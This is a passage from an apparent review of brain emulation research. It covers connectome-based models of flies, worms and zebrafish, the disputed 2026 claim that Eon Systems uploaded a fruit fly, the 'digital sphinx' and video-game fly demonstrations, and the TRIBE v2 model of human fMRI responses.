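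Learned circuits pose a more basic problem, which can be tested in the fly's mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) built a model of the mushroom body from FlyWire, with synapses that weaken as the fly learns, and trained it on 60 odours, one after another. Liu then tested whether the model remembered better with the real wiring than with shuffled wiring.

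The answer could depend on a number that isn't in the connectome. In one comparison, Liu shuffled the connections leaving the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. When Liu tuned the unknown settings separately for each network, accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring than with the shuffled wiring. When Liu allowed only settings compatible with imaging experiments, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real wiring. The difference depended on how many of the active Kenyon cells belonged to one subtype. At the share that imaging suggests, about 44%, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model must be missing something.

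Some conclusions were more robust. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning under every method of tuning, and the compass never held a direction without its real layout. This suggests that connectomes can reveal a learning circuit's broad design even when a model cannot yet use them to predict its details.

An emulation, though, would also have to reproduce the animal's memories. The fly vision model assumes that every connection between the same two cell types has the same strength per synapse, *α*. That is reasonable in a circuit that develops in much the same way in every fly. In a circuit that learns, experience can make two connections of the same type differ, and a shared *α* would erase any part of that difference that the synapse counts don't capture. Training on a task wouldn't restore it, because a model of the mushroom body trained to remember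 odours would learn the associations the researchers chose rather than the ones the fly had learned.

Those strengths would have to come from measurements of the individual animal. Synapse size gives a rough estimate, and in the digit-recognition networks even noisy estimates of strength raised the correlation between matching neurons above 0.9 at every density of connections. The second network in that test started from the noisy estimates, and training penalised it for moving away from them, so the high correlation is partly a result of the setup. In the mouse cortex, where neurons of the same type respond very differently from one another, each neuron may also need its own time constant and resting voltage. Functional connectomics would constrain all of these values more directly.

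## The worm and the larval zebrafish: recording almost every neuron

Functional connectomics is easiest in animals small and transparent enough for researchers to image most of their neurons at once under a microscope. Researchers have come closest to doing this in the worm *C. elegans* and the larval zebrafish, the only vertebrate in which they can record most of the brain cell by cell.

### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

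The worm's 1986 wiring diagram took 15 years to make and lists about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. It combines data from parts of several worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

A more serious problem is that the diagram doesn't show what a signal does when it arrives. The neuron AFD, for example, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY by releasing neuropeptides. Neuropeptides can also drift to neurons that have no synapse with the sender, and no wiring diagram includes those routes.

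Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signals between neurons directly. They engineered worms so that light could activate any chosen neuron, then held each worm still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others with calcium imaging. By combining data from 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

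The team then repeated the experiment in a simulation built from the connectome, estimating the sign of each connection from gene expression. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but the sizes matched badly. The usual measure of fit, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Here it was below 0. Agreement was still poor when the team kept the connectome's connections but chose the signs and strengths that best fitted the measurements.

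Signalling outside synapses explains some of the gap. In mutant worms that lack one of the main ways of releasing neuropeptides, the wiring predicted the signals somewhat better, though still poorly. In normal worms, activating the neuron RID, which has few, weak outgoing connections, produced strong responses in three types of neuron where the simulation predicted none. The mutation reduced or abolished these responses. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate entirely outside synapses.

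Some of the disagreement could come from the simulation's assumptions, such as how quickly neurons respond. The engineered worms were also unhealthy, crawling at less than a fifth of the normal speed. But many neuron pairs with a direct synapse showed no measurable response, and that finding doesn't depend on a simulation.

These results look much worse than the 91% accuracy of Shiu and colleagues' fly model, but the worm test was harder. The fly predictions were mostly yes-or-no answers about short pathways, while Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of every response across the head. Neuropeptides may also matter more in a worm one millimetre long because they don't have far to travel.

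### Minutes of recording from half the neurons

The worm's movements make it hard to record. Its head can swing almost twice its own width in a second, and the body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. According to Schons, the best recordings capture about half of the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in freely moving ones. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 study that did better, recording about 150 head neurons in some 60 moving worms, but for only 16 minutes per animal.

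Short recordings limit what a model can learn. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict later activity from earlier activity. The forecasts were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. If more data kept reducing the error at the rate they observed, a forecast of about two minutes would require some 8,400 worms. This estimate extends the trend far beyond the data, and a model with better biological assumptions might need fewer worms.

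### Worm models with bodies

People have been trying to simulate the worm since the 1990s. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated body and a set of neuron models. Electrical measurements existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to borrow many values from other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from its neurons to its body, so it can't respond to what it senses.

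BAAIWorm closes this loop. A team led by Lei Ma published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. It crawls towards the chemical in a zigzag, as real worms do. When the team removed the synapses or gap junctions, the simulated worm could no longer move forward properly.

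The neural network contains 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neuron models against electrical recordings and derived the settings of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. It then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those in calcium recordings.

The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This error measures how well the model was fitted, not how well it predicts new activity. The fitting procedure also didn't strictly require synapses to match the neurons' known transmitters, so some synapses could have the wrong sign and still help produce the right correlations.

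BAAIWorm cannot learn, because its connection strengths stay fixed after fitting. A real worm learns to approach smells that accompany food and to avoid those that accompany harm. The model also omits neuropeptides and more than half of the neurons, so it falls well short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation.

Another model, modWorm, uses the complete connectome. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* reports that it crawls forwards and backwards, turns, and avoids obstacles or threats when the researchers time the stimuli suitably. Realistic crawling is weak evidence that the simulated neurons behave like real ones, since many different neural settings can produce the same movement. Randi and colleagues' measurements allow a stricter test. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural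 dynamics* (2025) applies this test to a small group of neurons that control movement, stimulating each simulated neuron in turn and comparing the responses with those of real worms.

### Is the missing ingredient more data?

Critics of brain emulation argue that if wiring was not enough to copy the worm's 302 neurons, it will not be enough for a mouse or a human.

*The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) accepts that wiring is insufficient. It quotes the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote in 2013 that a wiring diagram alone would not reveal the dynamics of even two neurons. Haspel and colleagues think nobody has emulated the worm because nobody has measured what each neuron does with its inputs.

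Some researchers compare the worm's nervous system to a computer chip. To simulate a chip, an engineer needs a list of which transistors connect and a rule for how each one turns its input into an output. Researchers already have a list of which neurons connect in the worm. The rule for a neuron, called its input-output function, would predict its activity from the activity of all the cells that influence it and from the animal's internal state.

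Researchers can't reliably find these functions just by recording neural activity. The activity of two neurons may rise and fall together because one drives the other, or because a third drives both. Haspel and colleagues therefore propose activating and silencing neurons, alone and in combination, while recording all the others. No single worm could survive enough experiments, but every worm has the same identifiable neurons, so researchers could pool results from thousands of animals. They would then combine the functions in a simulated body and check whether it behaves like a worm, including under conditions not used for fitting.

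Randi and colleagues' data give this proposal some support. A simulation based on their measured signals predicted which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms better than the connectome-based simulation did. But the researchers activated only one neuron at a time, and a signal from one neuron to another may have passed through several others, so their measurements don't isolate the input-output function of any single cell.

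Testing combinations would take much longer. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs, so activating each pair once, at one test every 30 seconds, would take about 380 hours. Testing all of the roughly 4.5 million groups of three would take more than four years nonstop. The wiring diagram narrows the search, since most neurons don't connect directly to most others, but a neuron's inputs also include neuropeptides from neurons it isn't connected to. FAS's *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions* proposes a dedicated organisation for the work and notes that nobody has completed it in any animal.

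The reply explains why past worm models failed but doesn't show that the next one will succeed. In Randi and colleagues' experiments, activating the same neuron could produce responses that differed in size, and sometimes in sign, from trial to trial. If much of this variation comes from the worm's internal state, researchers will need to measure each function in many states. The past failures are good evidence against emulation from wiring alone, but much weaker evidence against emulation from wiring plus these measurements, because nobody has tried it.

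### Two hours in the brain of a fish

A zebrafish larva is transparent and can breathe through its skin, so researchers can hold it still under a microscope without anaesthetising it. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of how well models can forecast brain activity, based on a recording from one six-day-old larva.

The researchers fixed a larval zebrafish's head in place but left its tail free. A sheet of laser light swept through the brain while a camera imaged 72 layers, completing a full scan every 0.9 seconds. Over about two hours, this produced 7,879 scans, from which software extracted the activity of 71,721 neurons.

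During the recording, the fish saw nine kinds of visual scene, including moving dots, flashes, rotating patterns and darkness. Sensors picked up electrical signals from its tail, and a computer used them to move the scene as if the fish were swimming. In one condition, the team changed how far each stroke seemed to carry the fish, and the fish adjusted its effort. The recording therefore includes some interaction between brain and behaviour, which the mouse experiments with film clips mostly lacked.

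Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the recording covers 70 to 80% of the fish's neurons. The recording is too slow to show individual spikes. A newer method that measures voltage has reached more than 200 scans a second, but only for about a quarter to a third of the brain and in a single fish.

### Forecasting the next half-minute

The models in ZAPBench receive either the last 4 scans (about four seconds of activity) or the last 256 (about four minutes), and predict every neuron's activity for the next 32 scans (about 30 seconds). The team trained them on 70% of the data from eight of the conditions and kept 20% for testing. It also held out all of the ninth condition, in which the fish responds to differences in light, to test whether the models could predict activity in a condition they weren't trained on.

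The score is the mean absolute error. For a forecast *h* scans ahead, it is the average gap between the predicted activity *Â* and the recorded activity *A*, taken over all *N* neurons and all *T* starting times:

error(*h*) = (1 / (*T* × *N*)) × Σ |*Â* − *A*|

If a model predicts 0.1 and 0.3 for two neurons whose real values are 0.2 and 0.6, the errors are 0.1 and 0.3, and the score is their average, 0.2. Lower scores are better, but a score is hard to interpret by itself because errors tend to be smaller when a scene activates few neurons. The team therefore compared the models with two simple baselines that require no training.

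| Method | What it uses to forecast a neuron |
|---|---|
| Mean baseline | the neuron's average activity in the recent past |
| Stimulus baseline | the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the scene |
| Linear and Time-Mix | the neuron's own past |
| TiDE | the neuron's own past and the scene |
| TSMixer | the past of all the neurons |
| U-Net | video of the whole brain |

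Most of the trained models beat the baselines on average. With four seconds of context, the U-Net was the best, especially at predicting the next scan. But only 53 of 120 test runs beat the stimulus baseline when predicting 30 seconds ahead from so little context. With four minutes of context, the models did better at long range, and all except the linear one had similar scores.

This similarity is discouraging for anyone who wants to learn a brain's dynamics from recordings. Time-Mix forecasts each neuron without using the activity of the others, yet it did about as well as TSMixer, which could use the activity of all 71,721. Neurons in a brain constantly affect each other, so a model that leaves out these effects has not learned how the brain produces its activity, even if it scores well. The other models may not have learned much more.

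Other results also suggest the models learned little that would transfer to new situations. In the condition held out from training, the U-Net had an advantage only when predicting the next scan. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not improve it. Errors were larger in the pallium, a region that probably supports learning and memory.

The scoring method, mean absolute error, may also favour the wrong forecasts. If a neuron has a 30% chance of bursting to an activity of 1 and otherwise stays at 0, always predicting 0 gives an average error of 0.3, while always predicting 0.3 gives 0.42. Predicting that the neuron never bursts therefore scores best. Lueckmann and colleagues recognise that mean absolute error captures little about the overall pattern of activity and suggest adding scores for probabilistic forecasts.

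### What forecasting adds to predicting responses

A forecasting model has to predict some of the variation that normalized correlation discards as noise. If a fish responds weakly to a moving pattern because it has just given up swimming, the reason may be visible in its earlier brain activity but not in the pattern. In darkness, a model that predicts activity only from images has almost no input, even though the brain remains active.

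OmniMouse made similar forecasts for the mouse visual cortex, but most of the neurons that influence that area were outside the recording. The fish recording includes far more of the neurons that influence the activity being forecast.

Neural activity often changes slowly, so a model can do well for a few seconds by predicting little change, without capturing what causes the activity. Testing whether it has captured those causes by activating or silencing single neurons remains difficult in zebrafish. Nobody knows the lowest error a perfect model could reach, because some activity depends on random chemical events or on smells and sounds that the team didn't control.

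### Mapping the same fish

After the recording, the ZAPBench team imaged the fish's brain with an electron microscope to map its wiring. Google Research's *Open datasets* reports that a draft wiring map of a larval zebrafish whose activity had been recorded was finished and released in 2026, and describes it as the first complete connectome of a vertebrate. The fish appears to be the one from ZAPBench, since it was the same age and the same three institutions did the work.

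Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes the zebrafish wiring map as unfinished, so calling it "complete" overstates its progress. Proofreaders are partway through about 35 person-years of work on it. The map includes about 140,000 neurons, as well as sensory organs and connections to muscles. If that count is right and the mapped fish is the one recorded for ZAPBench, the recording covers about half of its neurons rather than 70 to 80%. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) similarly reports that researchers can examine both activity and wiring for "a majority of neurons".

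Wiring has already helped predict neural activity in a small part of the fish brain. In 2024, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem, many of which help control the eyes, and built a simple model from their connections. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. With the new map, researchers can try this across the whole brain and compare the model with recordings from the same animal.

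The first findings concern individual circuits. *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions in the Whole Brain*, a 2026 conference poster, describes loops of connections in the hindbrain that may help coordinate movement. It also describes a long-range loop that resembles the one between the thalamus and cortex in mammals.

The obvious next test is to add the real connections to forecasting models and see whether their predictions improve. The theory by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar gives some reason to expect that they will, since knowing the wiring of their networks made it possible to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons. But the fish map, like the others, doesn't measure synaptic strengths or show where neuropeptides go. Laboratories that received early access to the map have agreed not to submit papers or preprints based on it before December 2027.

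Researchers are also looking for a fish they can study beyond the larval stage. Ordinary zebrafish develop pigment that limits whole-brain imaging to their first week or two, and an adult has about 10 million neurons. *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that Janelia is shifting its focus from fruit flies to *Danionella*, another tiny transparent fish, to study how a brain controls behaviour.

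## The 2026 claim that a fruit fly had been uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. This was a stronger claim than emulation alone, because uploading usually means emulating a particular animal's or person's brain so fully that its memories and habits carry over.

The evidence was a video that Alex Wissner-Gross, one of Eon's founders, had posted shortly before. In it, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean off dust and then feeds, while lights flicker across a picture of its brain. Wissner-Gross attributed these behaviours to the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" in a post that Human Progress reprinted in part. On 8 March, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

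### How the virtual fly worked

Eon's engineers explained the system two days later in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). They had built it mostly from other researchers' published models. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' simulation, in which every neuron follows the same simple equation. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that is based on an X-ray scan of a real fly and moves in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Eon also ran Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system and fed its activity into the matching neurons of the brain model.

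The software runs the brain model and the virtual body in alternating 15-millisecond steps. If the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, for example, the software activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model and lets the activity spread for one step. It then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain, and converts their activity into instructions such as a walking speed or a turn. The body follows these instructions for one step, its movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

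Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a touch activates the sensory neurons and how far a given level of descending activity turns the body. Because the brain model has no nerve cord to coordinate the legs, Eon added control programs trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | activity of the neuron oDN1, which set the speed | trained walking controller |
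| Turning | activity of DNa01 and DNa02 | the same controller |
| Grooming | activity of the antennal grooming neurons | grooming controller |
| Feeding | activity of the motor neuron MN9 | hand-built link to the proboscis |
| Response to sights | activity with little effect on behaviour | nothing yet |
| Escape | activity of escape neurons | nothing yet |

Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which reveal a lot about where the car will go even if the engine isn't simulated. The comparison is fair, but it also means that anything able to activate those neurons appropriately would make the virtual fly walk. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which often act in groups, and Eon used only a handful.

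The hand-built links may also have masked errors in the brain model. In Minnick and colleagues' later simulation with a nerve cord, DNa02 would have turned the fly the wrong way. This error couldn't appear in Eon's system, because its engineers had specified which way DNa02 should turn the body.

The connectome did help to select the behaviour. Virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae, and the signal had to pass through the simulated brain to reach the neurons that command grooming. Shiu and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the model could relay this signal without a body. Eon added the closed loop, in which the fly's movements change its later sensations.

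### The objections

Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the uploaded fly. That figure comes from the original tests of Shiu and colleagues' brain model, before it had a body, so it doesn't measure the virtual fly's behaviour. Wissner-Gross's figure of 95% seems to come from the largest of those tests.

Fly researchers quickly noticed the problem. Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist, told The Verge in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon should have compared the fly's behaviour with real data on clearly defined measures. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because the model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the model uses predicted neurotransmitters to set whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory, but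 it has no measured strengths. The virtual fly also combines data from several animals, so it's unclear which individual fly Eon could have uploaded.

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, hopes people will eventually be able to upload preserved brains. He called the video misleading in a statement on X and argued that in a real upload, more than 100,000 neurons would behave as they do in a living fly doing the same things. Neuroscientists would first have to measure the electrical and molecular dynamics of each type of neuron and synapse, which he expects to take years and possibly decades.

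*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a body model with a built-in walking controller will hide the brain model's failures. If the brain model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the controller still turns it into a neat step. The virtual world also presents one task at a time, so only one action may make sense at any moment. A three-line program that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when touching food and otherwise walk towards food could probably produce a similar video.

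The foundation also points out that the flickering lights viewers saw represented neurons in the visual model. Eon itself calls that model's activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does.

Carboncopies describes the controllers as hard-coded, while Eon says they learned by imitation. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to connect the parts, but Eon's post describes links chosen by hand. In all of these accounts, the detailed leg movements came from outside the connectome.

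### Eon's replies

Eon was much more cautious in its technical post than its founders had been. It described the fly as a research and demonstration platform and warned against treating it as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. It also acknowledged that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Andregg had already conceded in the announcement that the fly couldn't form long-term memories.

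Andregg nevertheless stood by the word "uploaded". He told The Verge that uploading isn't "a binary concept" but comes in levels, and that the fly was a minimum viable product with many limitations. He said Eon and its collaborators thought the fly was conscious in a limited sense. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" seems the better term, because the brain model isn't a digital twin in the sense used for the mouse models.

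Emulation can indeed be done at different levels of detail. But if a simplified model with a real wiring map counts as a partial upload, Shiu and colleagues had already made one in 2024, which they called a computational model. Andregg's better argument is that a model with only connections, synapse counts, signs and a simple neuron equation shouldn't work at all unless the wiring contains a lot of information. The experiments on living flies support this. The video adds little evidence, because the controllers would have made almost any brain model look lifelike.

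### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington had been working on a related experiment since December 2025 and released it about two weeks after Eon's announcement. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk. In early 2025, Eon had approached Brunton and co-author John Tuthill about collaborating, but nothing came of it.

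They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on neurotransmitters. The fly's body had 148 sensor signals, which reported the angles and movements of its joints, and 42 motors in its six legs. The team fed the sensor signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through a random mixture, with no attempt to match touch to touch or smell to smell. A separate artificial network, the decoder, read the worm's motor neurons and sent commands to the legs. In simplified form:

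*x*(*t*+1) = *F*(*x*(*t*), *R* *s*(*t*)),  *u*(*t*) = *D*(*x*(*t*))

Here *s* stands for the sensor signals, *R* the random mixture, *x* the activity of the worm's neurons, *F* the rule determined by the worm's wiring, and *u* the commands to the legs. The team trained only the decoder, *D*. They used deep reinforcement learning, rewarding the decoder when the simulated legs moved like those of real walking flies.

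The "digital sphinx" walked realistically, with the right joint movements and coordination between legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Its ability to walk must therefore have come largely from the training.

Suppose, for example, that a step has four phases, and the worm network responds to the sensors with a different pattern of activity in each one. The decoder can learn that the first pattern means "lift", the second "swing forward", and so on. Rewiring the worm's neurons would change the four patterns, but the decoder could learn the new ones just as well. The wiring would affect the walking only if two patterns became too similar to tell apart. A realistic walk is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right wiring.

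The sphinx differs from Eon's system. Brunton's team trained a decoder to work out every leg movement from the network's activity, whereas Eon linked a few neurons by hand to controllers that could already walk. In Eon's fly, the signal from sugar to feeding also follows a pathway that biologists have tested. But in both systems the skill of walking lies outside the connectome, so lifelike movement doesn't show that the simulated brain is faithful.

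### The missing controls

The journal *eLife* published *The digital sphinx* and its reviews in August 2026. The editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more analysis. One reviewer pointed out that *The digital sphinx* asserted, but did not test, that a randomly connected network would do equally well. The reviewer proposed replacing the worm connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system.

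Without these controls, we can't rule out that the worm's wiring contributed something. Crawling and walking are both rhythmic, and two reviewers suggested that the decoder could have used real rhythm-generating circuits in the worm. One of them doubted that worm wiring would do as well at visual navigation. Brunton and colleagues report that the worm's neurons were active in cycles because the moving legs sent them cyclic signals. The worm's wiring therefore didn't need to generate a rhythm of its own, though it may still have done so.

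The method used to shuffle a connectome matters. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) distinguishes two. A weight shuffle keeps the same connections but exchanges their strengths. A connection shuffle changes which neurons connect but preserves how many connections each neuron has.

The second method is a demanding control. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* summarises an earlier experiment in which a trained model with the fly compass's real wiring held its direction with a median error of 1.7 degrees. It beat 29 of 30 randomly rewired networks, but only 24 of 30 that preserved each neuron's number of connections. If the real wiring had no advantage, it would still rank in the top two of 31 networks 6.5% of the time and in the top seven 23% of the time, so neither result is conclusive. In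 Liu's model of the compass, no network could hold a direction without the real layout, so whether the real wiring matters also depends on the model.

A shuffle can also give the control network an unfair advantage. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated animals that foraged for food, some with a compressed fly connectome and others with shuffled versions. The shuffled networks sent over 10% of the output from smell neurons directly to motor groups, compared with 0.012% in the real connectome, which gave them a shortcut from smell to movement that a fly lacks. Park found no difference in average success between the real and shuffled wiring over 600 generations, and the real wiring did slightly worse in the last test.

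Real wiring may still be useful in a trained controller. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and Zhang (2026) trained a network based on the fly connectome to move a simulated fly, and it learned from less experience than the networks they compared it with. This suggests the connectome is a good starting point for learning to control a fly's body, but it doesn't show that the trained network's neurons do what the fly's neurons do.

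### Flies that play video games

A second wave of demonstrations began in September 2026, after Google publicised the male fly connectome in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Within days, programmers had connected it to video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) lists the shooter *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

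In the *Doom* project, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the programmer's software translates neural activity into game controls. Damage to the player activates two dopamine neurons as a punishment signal. Gizmodo (2026) also describes the *Super Mario 64* video, in which Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and found that most of those with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said it had been overtrained on one song and failed on others, so it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, as the sphinx does, or trained the connectome's own connections. Mineault welcomes the public interest but considers a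 working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

A simulated fly might improve at *Doom* without learning from the game. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly learned to avoid an odour almost as well when the punishment came without the odour as when the two came together. A *Doom* experiment would need the same control, with punishments delivered at times unrelated to damage in the game.

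### Tests for a claim of emulation

One of the *eLife* reviewers asked how Brunton's team could have known their model was meaningless if they hadn't built it to be meaningless. Another suggested that a meaningful model might rely on only a few neurons, but a model that relies on only a few can still use the wrong ones. The following tests would be more informative.

1. Replace the connectome with rewired versions, retrain everything else with equal effort, and check whether the behaviour gets worse. The rewired networks should preserve each neuron's number of connections and should not gain shortcuts from senses to muscles. Running the body on random commands would also show how much it can do without a brain. Eon's post reports neither comparison.
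2. Compare activity inside the model with recordings from living animals, both during a behaviour and at rest. Carboncopies suggests checking whether a virtual fly's compass works like a real one.
3. Activate and silence the same neurons in the model and in living animals, using neurons that played no part in tuning the model. Shiu and colleagues' brain model passed many tests of this kind for feeding and grooming before Eon gave it a body.
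4. Test the model in situations its builders didn't prepare it for, and in different internal states. A hungry fly and a well-fed one should respond differently to the same sugar, but Eon's fly has no hunger.
5. If the claim is that a particular animal has been uploaded, apply Sandberg and Bostrom's memory test, in which researchers train the animal before the scan. A model of an untrained animal should not show the trained response. Eon's fly cannot take this test, because the FlyWire map comes with no record of what its fly had learned.

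## Models that predict human brain scans

Eon could build a virtual fly because other researchers had already mapped a fly's brain. Nobody has a comparable map of the human brain, and neither calcium imaging nor implanted electrodes can record activity across all of it. Models of the whole human brain therefore rely on measurements taken outside the skull, mainly fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce.

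### What one measurement averages over

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into cubes called voxels and produces one number per voxel for each scan. According to *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, a typical voxel is 3 millimetres wide in a 3-tesla scanner and 1 to 2 millimetres wide in a stronger, 7-tesla one. Each cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 40,000 neurons and 300 million synapses on average. A 3-millimetre voxel has a volume of 27 cubic millimetres, so if it lies entirely in the cortex it contains about 1.1 million neurons.

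| Voxel width | Volume | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 27 mm³ | 1.08 million | 8.1 billion |
| 2 mm | 8 mm³ | 320,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 1 mm | 1 mm³ | 40,000 | 300 million |

Estimates of neuron density vary. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* uses about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which would put about 430,000 neurons in the largest voxel.

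The signal is also slow. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, the blood's response to a brief stimulus makes the signal dip slightly for a second or two, rise to a peak after 4 to 5 seconds, and then stay below its starting level for about 10 seconds. If every neuron in the 3-millimetre voxel fired once a second, the voxel would produce about 16 million spikes in the 15 seconds this response takes.

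Very different activity can therefore produce the same scan. For example, total firing in a voxel could rise by 10% because every neuron fires 10% more often, or because a tenth of the neurons double their rate while the rest stay the same. If the blood signal depended only on total firing, which is a simplification, no fMRI scanner could tell these cases apart.

MEG follows activity from one millisecond to the next, but it too measures large groups of neurons. According to *Brain Functional Connectivity Through Phase Coupling of Neuronal Oscillations*, tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons, lined up in the same direction, usually have to be active together to produce a detectable field. Researchers can only roughly estimate where in the brain the field came from.

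### From a film to a predicted scan

TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026, predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people. The team trained the model on scans from only 25 of these people, who accounted for 452 hours, and kept the 666 hours from the other 695 people for testing.

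Four of the 25 participants watched episodes of *Friends* in the scanner. Three AI models first convert each episode into numbers. V-JEPA 2 processes the most recent four seconds of video, Wav2Vec-BERT processes the sound, and the language model Llama 3.2 processes each spoken word together with the 1,024 words before it. Other developers and other Meta teams had already trained these models on large collections of human media, and the TRIBE team left them unchanged.

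The software compresses each model's output to 384 numbers, which makes 1,152 numbers for every half-second of the episode. A transformer then combines the numbers across a window of 100 seconds. A final layer converts the result, *z*, into the predicted blood signal *r* for person *p*:

*r*(*t*) = *W*ₚ × *z*(*t*)

Here *W*ₚ is a table of weights fitted to that person's scans. The model makes predictions for 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex and 8,802 voxels in deeper regions. Because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, the team paired each scan with what the person had seen and heard five seconds earlier.

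The model also has a shared set of weights for predicting the responses of people who weren't in the training data. During training, the software used these in place of the personal weights in a random 10% of cases, so they were trained to predict a typical response.

### How well it predicts new people and tasks

The team first tested the model on the 695 new people without retraining it, by comparing its predictions with each group's average response. In the best recordings, which came from a 7-tesla scanner, the correlation was about 0.4, twice the correlation between a typical participant's own scan and the average of the others. This comparison favors the model, because one person's scan contains a lot of noise and a model's prediction contains none.

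To predict an individual's brain activity, the team briefly retrained TRIBE v2 on at most an hour of that person's scans. It then scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. Some of this gain must come from the earlier training on other people's scans, since the linear model also improved when trained on several people. But TRIBE v2 still did better than a linear model with the same training data and the same three sets of AI features, so the transformer also helps.

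An earlier version of TRIBE narrowly won the Algonauts 2025 competition, in which 263 teams predicted brain responses to films. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) lists average correlations of 0.215 for TRIBE and 0.210 for the runner-up, and notes that all the teams used the same general strategy of combining features from several kinds of AI model.

Raw correlations like these are low partly because the scans are noisy. *TRIBE* (2025) reports a normalized correlation of 0.54 for the earlier version and describes this as 54% of the explainable variance. The correct figure is about 29%, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation, as with the mouse twins. The model came close to the noise ceiling in areas that process sound and language.

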